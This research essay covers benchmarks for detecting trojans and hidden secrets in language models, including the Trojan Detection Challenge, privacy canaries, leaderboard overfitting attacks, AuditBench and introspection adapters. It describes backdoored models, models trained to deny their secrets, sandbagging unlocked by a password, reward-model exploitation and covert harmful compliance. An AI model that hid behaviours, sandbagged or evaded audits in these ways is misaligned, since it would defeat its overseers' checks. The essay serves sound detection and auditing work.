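Putting secrets in the same model doesn't make them equally hard to find. In this network, with an entry called FEUD, 92% of people recognised the clownfish patch but only 3% recognised the apple. The standard deviation across the 12 trojans was 37 percentage points, similar to the larger spreads between separately trained models.

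Five entries also guessed the undisclosed triggers.

| Trigger | Wrong label | How often it worked | Correct entries | Wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoon | Lawn mower | 24% | 5 of 5 | None |
| Carrot | Drum | 32% | 3 of 5 | Barrel, basket |
| Chair | Coho salmon | 18% | 4 of 5 | White dog |
| Potted plant | Punching bag | 40% | 3 of 5 | Boxing gloves, Christmas tree |

Some of the wrong guesses make sense. A barrel looks like a drum, and boxing gloves often appear beside a punching bag, so these entrants had probably found ordinary associations that the network had learned for the label. A search for a hidden trigger can turn up any of these associations instead.

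Two entries named all four triggers. Even if the four results were independent, a perfect score on four secrets would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 53%. The four results also come from one trained network and involve one kind of trigger, so they are weaker evidence than results from four separate networks would be.

### A thousand trojans in one language model

The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge used two Pythia models, with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion weights, each containing 1,000 trojans. Each trojan links a trigger phrase to a target text, such as a harmful computer command, and each model has 100 targets with ten triggers apiece. NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* describes the task as finding the triggers.

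Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024) report in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* that teams received all 100 targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the 800 triggers for the other 80. The teams also had the original model's weights, which a real defender might not have.

The final score averaged two measures. The reverse-engineered attack success rate measured how closely the model's response to the team's phrases matched the target output, and recall measured how closely those phrases resembled the planted triggers. Both used BLEU, which counts the short runs of words that two texts share.

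| Method | Recall | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ, supplied as a baseline | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| GBDA, supplied as a baseline | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| UAT, supplied as a baseline | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| ARCA | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, standard version | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 |

GCG starts from a phrase and repeatedly swaps a word fragment for one that makes the target more likely. The winners could produce almost any target, but their recall was hardly better than the 0.14 to 0.17 that random sentences would score through accidental matches. Their combined score of 0.58 came mostly from phrases the organisers had never planted.

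*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), which looks back on the challenge, suggests that the gap between the two measures may grow with model size, but doesn't test this. Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), who won the contest for the smaller model, write in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* that no team reliably identified the planted triggers. In the final version of the smaller model, GCG could improve on all but about a third of the planted triggers, so a search that started at the right answer would usually move away from it.

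They also found that a search for a phrase that produced one target went much faster if it started from a known trojan trigger for a completely different target, sometimes needing only one to three steps. Teams could therefore use each success to speed up the next search, and Maloyan and colleagues describe a system that saved successful phrases in growing pools and used them as starting points.

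Finding one trojan would not help a team find the next across 1,000 separately trained models with unrelated weights. It's unclear what connected the trojans here, but the organisers had trained the models to resist standard search methods, which may have played a part. A success rate in this setting partly measures how easily a team can get from one trojan to the next, a skill that would not help with a model that has only one.

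Tuning can also make an investigation much faster. In the challenge, Straznickas and colleagues cut the average time to force a target text from 120 seconds to 17 on one A100. A full entry had 20 phrases for each of 80 targets, or 1,600 phrases in total. Finding them all would have taken 53 hours at the original speed, which was over the two-day limit, but less than eight at the improved speed.

### How many secrets does a shared model count for?

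If results for secrets in the same model have a correlation of *r*, then *c* secrets in one model are worth

*c*/(1 + (*c* − 1)*r*)

secrets in separate models. With *r* = 0.2, ten secrets count as 3.6. With *r* = 0.05, a thousand count as about 20. However many secrets a builder adds, one model never counts for more than 1/*r*.

The builder can't estimate *r* from a single model, because the same random variation in training affects every secret in it. They need several models with several secrets each to see whether secrets are generally easier to elicit from some models than from others.

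In the $3,000 budget, suppose $15 of a variant's $20 pays for the model and $5 for the secret. A model with five secrets and four runs on each would cost $80, so $2,280 would buy 28 such models with 140 secrets. The standard error would fall from 4.0 points to 3.8 if the correlation between secrets in the same model were 0.2, but rise to 4.7 if it were 0.5. Sharing models saves little here because runs are a large part of the cost. It makes more sense when training costs hundreds of dollars and runs are cheap.

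If each secret has a 20% chance of failing its admission test, only about a third of five-secret models will have five working secrets. Rejecting the rest would be wasteful, so the builder should keep them and exclude only the failed secrets from scoring. Trigger phrases suit models with several secrets better than Taboo words do, because two secret words in one model compete for a single answer.

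### Canaries and the exposure score

For years, privacy researchers have put many secrets in one model. The secrets in *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) are canaries, random sequences that researchers add to training data to see whether the model memorises them. One canary was "The random number is 281265017".

Carlini and colleagues rank the true canary among all the sequences that they could have inserted, from most to least likely according to the model. If there are *N* possibilities and the true one has rank *r*, then

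exposure = log₂ *N* − log₂ *r*.

The number above ranked first among a billion possibilities, so its exposure was about 30 bits. Sequences the model had never seen would have a median exposure of 1 bit.

The same score would work for any elicitation method that ranks candidates, such as the logit lens. If the logit lens ranks "moon" fifth in a pool of 1,000 words, an exact-match test records a failure, but the exposure is 7.6 bits out of a possible 10, compared with an average of about 1.4 bits for random rankings. Exposure can therefore detect weak signals in fewer runs. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) uses it to detect slight memorisation in fine-tuned models that never output the secret code. The maximum exposure depends on the size of the pool, so scores from pools of different sizes aren't comparable.

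Canaries can also have different strengths within one model. Carlini and colleagues tested Smart Compose, Google's system for completing sentences in emails, by inserting canaries between one and 10,000 times. Training used 32 GPUs and a billion sequences, so a separate model for every frequency would have taken a lot of compute. Very rare canaries left no sign of memorisation. At 10,000 insertions, exposure reached 10 bits, which is far too low to extract the canary.

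A builder could copy this by training several triggers into one model with different numbers of examples, to see how strongly a secret must be trained in before a method finds it. But canaries, unlike the secrets in Taboo models, appear word for word in the training data, and nobody trains the model to use or deny them. A method that recovers canaries may only be good at recovering memorised text.

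### Auditing with one training run

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee about training. In its simplest form, adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of *e*^ε, so a small ε means strong privacy. Researchers audit the guarantee by trying to work out whether a particular example was in the training data. The usual method trains the model hundreds of times. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, replaced this with four steps:

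1. Prepare many canaries and flip a fair coin for each to decide whether to include it.
2. Train the model once.
3. Guess which canaries it saw, skipping any that are too uncertain.
4. Calculate a lower limit on ε from the share of correct guesses.

If the guarantee holds, each guess is right with probability at most *e*^ε/(*e*^ε + 1), which is 86% for ε = 1.8 and 98% for ε = 4. On an image classifier with a proven upper limit of 4 on ε, the method showed that ε was at least 1.8. The canaries reduced the model's accuracy by less than 5%. As *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) points out, the audit then takes no more compute than training the model.

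The argument for putting many secrets in one model instead of using many models depends on the privacy guarantee, which an elicitation benchmark doesn't have. Steinke and colleagues prove that under this guarantee, a high number of correct guesses is no more likely than it would be if the guesses were independent and had the permitted accuracy. Interference between canaries can hide a leak by making the lower limit too low, but it can't make a safe algorithm look unsafe. An elicitation benchmark has to estimate an average, which interference can raise or lower.

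*How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett, 2025) uses toy algorithms to show how much a one-run audit can miss. One algorithm receives a list of zeros and ones and outputs only whether the number of ones is odd or even. Someone who knows none of the inputs can guess each one no better than chance, even though the output would reveal any input to someone who knew all the others. Hints that mix several secrets could similarly confuse an investigator.

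Another of their algorithms publishes all its inputs with probability *p* and otherwise publishes nothing. With *p* = 0.1, the best average accuracy is 55%, but in any one run accuracy is either 100% or no better than random guessing. Similarly, if training happened to make a model unusually leaky, all its secrets would be affected in the same way, and testing a thousand of them would reveal no more about the typical model than testing one.

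*Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) concludes that an audit of *n* canaries in one run is possible only if the algorithm has at least *n* independent sources of randomness. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) estimates how training examples affect one another to pick canaries that are easy to detect and interfere little with each other.

Assigning secrets to models by coin flip is the part of the design most worth borrowing. Suppose a builder prepares 20 secrets, each a trigger with its own response, and trains ten models, flipping a coin for every secret in every model to decide whether to include it. On average, this gives 100 cases with the secret present and 100 with it absent. Each secret is a target in some models and a control in others, so the builder can separate how hard a secret is to find from how easily a model reveals its secrets. These 200 cases come from only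 20 secrets and ten training runs, so the error bar should account for variation across both.

### Secrets in the prompt

Changing a secret takes the least work when it is in the prompt, and the main example is Cywiński and colleagues' side-constraint model. They trained it on 43,000 samples, compared with 300 game conversations for each Taboo word, but afterwards each new secret requires only a new line of encoded text. With *T* close to zero, the best design is to use a new secret for every run.

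The saving applies only to the secrets, since all the runs still share the random effects of one model's training. Training five such models with different seeds and giving each 100 instructions would show how much those effects matter.

The model also keeps these secrets for a different reason. A Taboo model inferred its word from examples, and whatever it learned is in its weights. The side-constraint model learned only a general habit and reads the particular instruction each time. A version that takes even less compute skips training, and an ordinary model keeps the secret because it is following the instruction "Your word is gold. Never reveal it."

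These differences affect which methods work. A trick that makes a model repeat its prompt would expose a secret in the prompt but not one in the weights. A tool that reads activations could find a secret in the prompt at the position where the model read it. Comparing the model's weights with the base model's would reveal nothing about which secret is in the prompt, since the weights are the same whatever the secret is. Secrets in the prompt are therefore useful for debugging the referee and estimating the cost of a run, but a method's score on them is poor evidence of how well it would find a secret learned in training.

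## Keeping investigators from fitting their methods to the benchmark

Even if a benchmark's builder drew the secrets fairly and trained enough models, a method can overfit, which means it does better on the benchmark than it would on new cases. Investigators keep whatever changes raise their scores, so a good score may eventually mean only that a method suits these particular models. In a population of secret-keeping models, overfitting can happen in three ways.

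| What the method fits | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Known secrets | An agent tries "moon" early because published Taboo models hide it | Fresh secrets |
| The test set | A team submits 100 versions and reports the best one | More variants, fewer submissions |
| The recipe | A detector reacts to a quirk of the training data that all the variants share | Variants made by other recipes |

Twenty new words also give the referee a new test set, but teams can overfit that one too after enough submissions. The training recipe also stays the same, so a method that detects a side effect of training, such as the traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves in a model's activations, will work just as well on new variants from the same script.

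### Fresh secrets

Once the recipe runs without supervision, building models with fresh secrets is the cheapest of the three remedies. At $20 a variant, 20 new Taboo models cost $400. The builder draws the new words from the same pool by the same rule, leaving out those already used, so the pool must be large. If it contains 30 occupations and 20 are already public, a guesser has only ten candidates left.

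The builder can also tell how far a method has fitted the old variants by comparing its success rates on the old and fresh sets. With 20 variants in each set, five runs per variant and a standard deviation of 30 percentage points between secrets, the difference has a standard error of about 11 points. A gap of less than about 22 points could therefore be luck.

An investigator can learn a secret without anyone cheating. The public Taboo adapters have the secret word in their names, so an agent with web access could find it while looking up the base model. A language model trained on web pages about the benchmark may have already seen the list of secrets. The referee should give variants neutral names and block web access. Feedback on individual variants can also leak secrets. If the referee tells a team that its guess for variant 7 was right, the team knows that secret from then on.

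### The best of a hundred

Suppose that 100 equally good methods compete on 20 secrets, with one run on each, and that every method has a true success rate of 50%. If their results are independent, the winner's apparent lead follows in three steps:

1. Each method's score has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/20), or 11.2 percentage points.
2. The highest of 100 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean.
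3. The best method therefore appears 2.51 × 11.2 = 28 points too good, with a score of about 78%.

With 1,000 secrets, the standard error is 1.6 points and the winner appears only 4 points too good. The table gives the average excess for other cases. (The bell curve slightly exaggerates it for 20 secrets.)

| Methods or versions tried | 20 secrets | 100 secrets | 1,000 secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
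| 10 | 17 points | 8 points | 2 points |
| 100 | 28 points | 13 points | 4 points |
| 1,000 | 36 points | 16 points | 5 points |

Adding secrets reduces the excess much more than limiting submissions does. Cutting submissions from 1,000 to ten roughly halves it, while raising the number of secrets from 20 to 1,000 reduces it by a factor of seven.

Real methods aren't independent, since some secrets are easy for many of them. If the results of any two methods have a correlation of 0.5, the excess on 20 secrets falls from 28 points to 20. For 100 slightly different versions of one method, with a correlation of 0.9, the excess is about 9 points.

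A team can do more damage by using each score to design its next submission. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) describe an attack on contests with yes-or-no answers, such as whether each model has a trojan. The attacker submits many random lists of answers, keeps those that score at least 50%, and then submits their majority answer for each model. The kept lists are right slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. With 100 models and 100 random lists, the final submission would score about 71% even though the attacker never looked at a model, but it would score 50% on any other models.

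The referee can guard against this by holding back some variants and using them only once. If the referee picks the best of 100 methods on the test set and then scores it on an unused holdout set, the expected score is the true 50%, but the holdout set can't be reused afterwards.

### Scores that reveal less

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) presents Thresholdout, an algorithm that lets investigators consult a holdout set many times. It compares a method's score on the open data with its score on the holdout set. If the two are close, the investigator learns only that they are close. If they are far apart, the investigator gets the holdout score with random noise added. A method that hasn't overfitted therefore uses up almost none of the holdout set's protection against overfitting. The number of checks can grow exponentially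 with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number that reveal overfitting grows no faster than the square of that size.

Another of their methods, SparseValidate, answers only yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the success rate at least 70%?" After *b* answers, an investigator who reacts to them can have arrived at no more than 2ᵇ different methods, so the risk that the final method gets a misleading score is at most 2ᵇ times the risk for a method fixed in advance.

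By this count, a small population can offer little protection. A method with a true rate of 50% has a 0.6% chance of scoring 80% or more on 20 secrets. The upper bound on that chance rises to 9% after four answers and passes 100% after eight, where it no longer guarantees anything. With 1,000 secrets, the bound would stay below 100% for more than 250 answers.

The Ladder, which is Blum and Hardt's answer to their own attack, is a rule for public leaderboards:

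1. Score the new submission on the hidden data.
2. If it beats the team's previous best by more than a set margin, publish the new score, rounded.
3. Otherwise, publish the previous best again.

The Ladder hides small changes in a team's score, which are mostly luck. With *k* submissions and *n* hidden examples, its worst error is roughly (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3), whereas an ordinary leaderboard's error can grow like √(*k*/*n*). When Blum and Hardt tried their attack on 4,000 hidden labels, the ordinary leaderboard quickly became inaccurate as submissions increased, but the Ladder was only slightly off.

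They also give a version that sets the margin automatically at one standard error of the paired difference between the new submission and the previous best. On 20 secrets, with a standard deviation of 40 points between paired results, the margin would be 9 points. A team that improved its method enough to find one more word would see no change on the leaderboard. This is correct, because one more word is weak evidence of improvement, but teams would find it frustrating. The formal guarantee is also too weak to be useful at this size, since with 100 submissions and 20 secrets the expression above comes to about 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1.

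### Is this a problem in practice?

Ordinary machine learning contests have shown less overfitting than the theory might suggest. Blum and Hardt reran a real Kaggle contest, with 1,785 valid submissions from 200 teams, under the Ladder's rules. The rankings barely changed because there had been little overfitting. On new test sets for two image benchmarks, models' accuracy fell by 3% to 15% for CIFAR-10 and 11% to 14% for ImageNet, but *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes most of this to differences between the old and new images. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who react only to clear improvements are in effect already following the Ladder.

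I would not expect this to carry over to secret-keeping models without some care.

The Kaggle contest scored its public leaderboard on 3,600 examples, while a population of 20 Taboo models has only 20 secrets, so luck could affect the contest's scores far less.

Detailed feedback also weakens the protection. Allouah and Duchi (2026) point out in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that when a benchmark has several criteria, a submission can be the best in several ways, and each new record reveals something about the hidden data. They attacked four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria, using thousands of random submissions and a final vote. The attacker's submission came first on the reused data but not on fresh data in 49% of trials when the leaderboard showed only new records in the overall score, and in 95% when it showed the results by task for every submission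 that no earlier one beat on all tasks. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often this problem occurs in ordinary development.

This conflicts with the earlier advice to publish the success rate for every secret, which other researchers need for paired comparisons. The builder can resolve the conflict by publishing only the overall score while a test set is in use, and the full table of success rates once the set is no longer used.

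### TrojAI's check on its own detectors

TrojAI's evaluators checked for overfitting by running the detectors that teams had submitted for the February 2021 image round on that round's training, test and holdout sets. A detector that had memorised its training models should do much better on the training set than on the other two. One that had been fitted to the leaderboard should do better on the test set than on the holdout set.

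They often found the first pattern but not the second. One team's second, third and fourth entries did very well on the training models and poorly on the rest. Its fifth entry did worse on the training models, but its other two scores improved, and the team passed the threshold for completing the round.

The evaluators looked for fitting to the test set in graphs of several teams' scores over time and report no statistical test, so they could have missed a small amount. Still, the graphs are good evidence that hiding the models and returning only a score can keep a leaderboard's scores reliable for the length of a round.

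The holdout models came from the same recipe as the test models, however, so this comparison can't detect fitting to the recipe. To test for that, the evaluators ran detectors from three image rounds (August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021) on models from the other rounds. Many did well only on their own round. A team from the University of California San Diego did well on the December models but poorly on the other two sets, and SRI's February detectors failed on the two earlier rounds.

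The team that included Purdue did better with each round. Its August detectors worked poorly on the February models. By February, its detectors worked well on the February and August models and passably on the December ones. This improvement could have come simply from seeing more kinds of model, which is encouraging for a builder who can use several recipes. But even this team's December detectors did not generalize to the February models, which the team had not yet seen.

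### Sealed testing

In TrojAI, the evaluators ran the teams' programs on the evaluators' own server. This would also work for secret-keeping models, but an agent built on a commercial language model has to contact that model's provider, and it could use an unrestricted connection to send the variants' replies to the team. The referee can allow connections only to that provider, or ask teams to use an open model that runs on the server. Error messages and logs can leak as much information as a score, so the referee should return only the score and a note on whether the program finished.

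Sealed testing makes the referee pay for the runs. At $2 a run, one submission tested on 81 variants with four runs each costs about $650, which is a reason to limit submissions regardless of statistical considerations.

*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) uses simulation to estimate the largest safe number of submissions, but describes the result as a ballpark that depends on the models. The best-of-many calculation gives a rough guide. The design with 81 variants had a standard error of 4 points, so the best of ten equally good submissions would look about 6 points too good, and the best of 100 about 10. The overestimate could be larger if teams adjust their methods in response to their scores. A limit also fails if one team opens several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of test data that the Ladder needs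 grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds.

TrojAI's other precaution was to shrink the public training set, in one case from 1,656 models to 48. A detector trained on a smaller set can learn far fewer of the recipe's regularities, including accidental ones, so the team has to rely more on ideas about how trojans work. But small training sets are easier to memorise, and they rule out methods that learn from whole populations, which are among the most promising for language models.

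### Which variants did AuditBench hold back?

Sheshadri and colleagues reserved 12 of AuditBench's 56 models for tuning their tools. These cover six behaviours: animal welfare, deference to users, defending objects, secret loyalty, opposition to AI regulation and invented citations. For each behaviour, they used one model trained on documents and one trained on conversations, both with the milder training against confession.

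The published results also include the 12 development models. Sheshadri and colleagues report 64 runs per tool for animal welfare and for deference, 16 on each of four models, two of which were development models. The headline averages therefore mix models the team tuned on with models it didn't.

The effect is probably small. If tuning had raised a tool's success rate by 20 points on the 12 development models, its average over all 56 would be only about 4 points too high, and the best tool beat the default by 22.5 points. That tool, scaffolded text completion, succeeded in 82.6% of runs on document-trained models with the stronger training against confession, none of which were development models, and in 86.6% of runs on those with the milder training. Averaging over only the eight behaviours that played no part in development, which leaves 32 models, would avoid the effect.

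Elsewhere, researchers have mostly held back prompts rather than secrets, as in AuditBench's confession test and the Taboo studies by Cywiński and colleagues (October 2025) and Karvonen and colleagues. To test a method on new secrets, a builder must hold back whole variants, including every version of the same secret.

### Methods that train on a population

Held-out secrets matter even more for methods that use a population as training data. These methods usually train one extra adapter across many models with known secrets, so that any of those models will describe its own secret when the adapter is attached. Investigators hope the same adapter will work on a model with an unknown secret.

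Goel and colleagues trained an adapter on 4,660 models to name hidden topics triggered by a numerical code. The adapter worked almost as well with a new kind of trigger, an invisible character, so it had not simply fitted the code. Its score fell from 4.76 out of 5 to 4.66, or to 4.58 when the character could appear anywhere in the message.

The adapter had fitted the type of secret, though, and failed on models that had learned news stories. A second adapter, trained on 8,760 news models, scored 4.22 on new headlines but 1.22 on hidden topics, where asking the model directly scored 1.21.

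Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, used fewer models and more variety. They made 682 models in eight categories:

| Category | Models | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks | 100 | Mentions tidal pools in any context |
| Rare quirks | 100 | Occasionally adds made-up times |
| Backdoors | 100 | Introduces errors only when correcting spelling |
| Simple rules of thumb | 98 | Always picks the cheapest home |
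| Harmful role-play | 100 | Plays down fire risks |
| Benign role-play | 100 | Acts as a safety-minded medical expert |
| Harmful behaviour, often among distractions | 56 | Encourages unhealthy dependence |
| Deliberate underperformance | 28 | Answers maths correctly only with a password |

To guard against fitting to the recipe, they also mixed ordinary chat into some of the training data, included false triggers that had no effect, and removed sentences in which a model stated its rule outright. After the main training, they used preference training to favour accurate reports over invented ones.

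Their experiments with Qwen3-14B tested adapters on new secrets and, separately, on models made with new recipes. Adapters trained on one category correctly described 20.5% of held-out behaviours from the training categories, and an adapter trained on seven categories described 64.4%. On AuditBench, whose models other researchers had made differently, the rate rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five and then stopped rising. The largest adapter did about six times as well on the held-out behaviours as on AuditBench, which a test on held-out behaviours alone would not have shown.

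More models of the same kinds did not help with this. In an experiment with Llama 3.3 70B, using only 40% of the behaviours in each category left the AuditBench result unchanged. The mix of categories mattered more. Adapters trained without the benign role-play models described 40.5% of AuditBench's behaviours on average, compared with 25.6% for those trained with them. This may be because 100 harmless examples taught the adapter to expect harmless behaviour.

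### How well do introspection adapters travel?

With the main Llama adapter as a tool, AuditBench's investigator agent succeeded in 59% of runs. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that uses the model's internals. The adapter's lead may be smaller, because Sheshadri and colleagues now report 58.0% for scaffolded text completion. The figures may also come from different versions of the models, since some of AuditBench's models had to be retrained.

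The 59% might be slightly high for another reason. Shenoy and colleagues trained this adapter on six of the eight categories because that gave the best overall performance, and used a seven-category adapter for models that underperform on purpose because it did better on them. If they compared the adapters on the evaluation models, this is a mild case of fitting to the test set. AuditBench is also not fully independent of their work, since it uses the same base model and shares three authors.

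The adapter got some way on other models too:

- Nine models had learned to answer harmful requests in a cipher. With five guesses, the method identified the harmful compliance in 57.8% of attempts, and at least once for seven of the nine, but never mentioned the cipher.
- One model had learned to exploit the biases of a reward model, which is a program that grades answers during training. The adapter brought out 16 of its 52 known behaviours, compared with two without it, but not the goal behind them.
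- Two models from the UK AI Security Institute hid their abilities, and ten earlier methods had failed to detect this reliably. With the adapter, 33.0% of their answers claimed some such underperformance, but so did 15.8% of answers from AuditBench models that don't underperform.

The last result clearly reflects the adapter's training. The adapter usually reported that the model would fail on certain topics unless the user gave a password, as in its own training examples, but these models did not behave that way. Shenoy and colleagues warn that the adapter often attributes behaviours from its training data to models that lack them. They had no benign Llama models as controls for this test, so they could not measure how often the adapter would wrongly flag a benign model.

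Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested the released Qwen3-14B adapter on seven behaviours and a control. They asked 100 questions five times each and counted a question as a hit if any of the five answers described the behaviour. The hit rate was 100% for a model that slips French phrases into its replies and for one that answers in the format of a computer terminal, but zero for a model that switches entirely to French.

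The two perfect scores may be for behaviours the adapter had already seen in training. Kutsyk and Zieliński reconstructed the default split from the published training script, and both behaviours fell in the training set. They couldn't confirm that the released adapter was trained on that split. On a third behaviour from the same collection, the hit rate was close to zero.

They also retrained several behaviours with different settings, which is the closest anyone has come to changing only the training recipe. One version used the same settings as the models the introspection adapter was trained on. The other used a larger LoRA adapter on the first 31 of 40 layers.

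| Behaviour | Hit rate with the familiar settings | Hit rate with the new settings |
|---|---|---|
| Slips in French phrases | 100% | 10% |
| Switches to French | 13% | 0% |
| Gives obviously false answers | 16% | 8% |
| Gives dangerous advice | 34% | 37% |
| Brings up German nationalism | 0% | 33% |

The first row gives the strongest evidence, because the behaviour and its data were the same. Kutsyk and Zieliński's own method still found the behaviour in 61% to 81% of questions under every setting, so the model had not lost it. Adding the missing layers back did not help (4%), which suggests that the size and strength of the LoRA adapter made the difference. The last three rows are harder to interpret. Those behaviours spread beyond the training examples only under the new settings, so a low rate under the familiar settings may just mean that there was less to find. Each cell also has only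 one model, so training luck could explain some of the differences.

Across all eight models, 59% of the introspection adapter's answers described a behaviour that the model didn't have, and on two of the models at least 99% did. Kutsyk and Zieliński's alternative, which trains a new adapter for each model under study, lowered the false share to 29%. It doesn't need a population, but it requires the model's training data, which would reveal the secret for most secret-keeping models.

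### Models from strangers

A stricter test uses models that nobody made for a benchmark and that have no planted secrets. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) downloaded 213 adapters for Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B from Hugging Face. They measured how fine-tuning had changed each model's answers to 1,523 harmful requests, and trained introspection adapters to report whether the model had become safer, riskier or neither in a given category, such as fraud or malware.

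They split the models by owner, so no one's uploads appeared in both the training and test sets. People who publish several adapters tend to reuse their data and settings, so a random split would have let the method recognise an owner's habits. The table gives the share of correct answers on models from owners who were not in the training set.

| Method | Qwen, familiar categories | Qwen, new categories | Gemma, familiar categories | Gemma, new categories |
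|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always giving the commonest training answer | 64.6% | 48.4% | 53.7% | 51.0% |
| Standard introspection adapter | 71.6% | 47.0% | 52.7% | 43.6% |
| Yoshida and colleagues' version | 72.6% | 56.3% | 60.6% | 51.9% |

The standard adapter beat the fixed answer in only one of the four columns. The new version, which processes the fine-tuning changes separately from the base model's output, beat the fixed answer in all four, though by less than a point in the last. Both did better on a score that weights the three possible answers equally, where a fixed answer does badly, so they had learned something. But the test set was only about a tenth of the 213 models, and about 20 models are too few to distinguish methods that are a few points apart.

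Splitting by owner is easy to copy. A builder with several recipes can put all the variants from one recipe in the same set and keep at least one recipe, preferably another team's, out of development. The recipes are then also a sample, so variation between them adds to the error no matter how many variants each one has. A score averaged over three recipes is an unreliable guide to a fourth, just as results on three Taboo words are an unreliable guide to the rest of the list.
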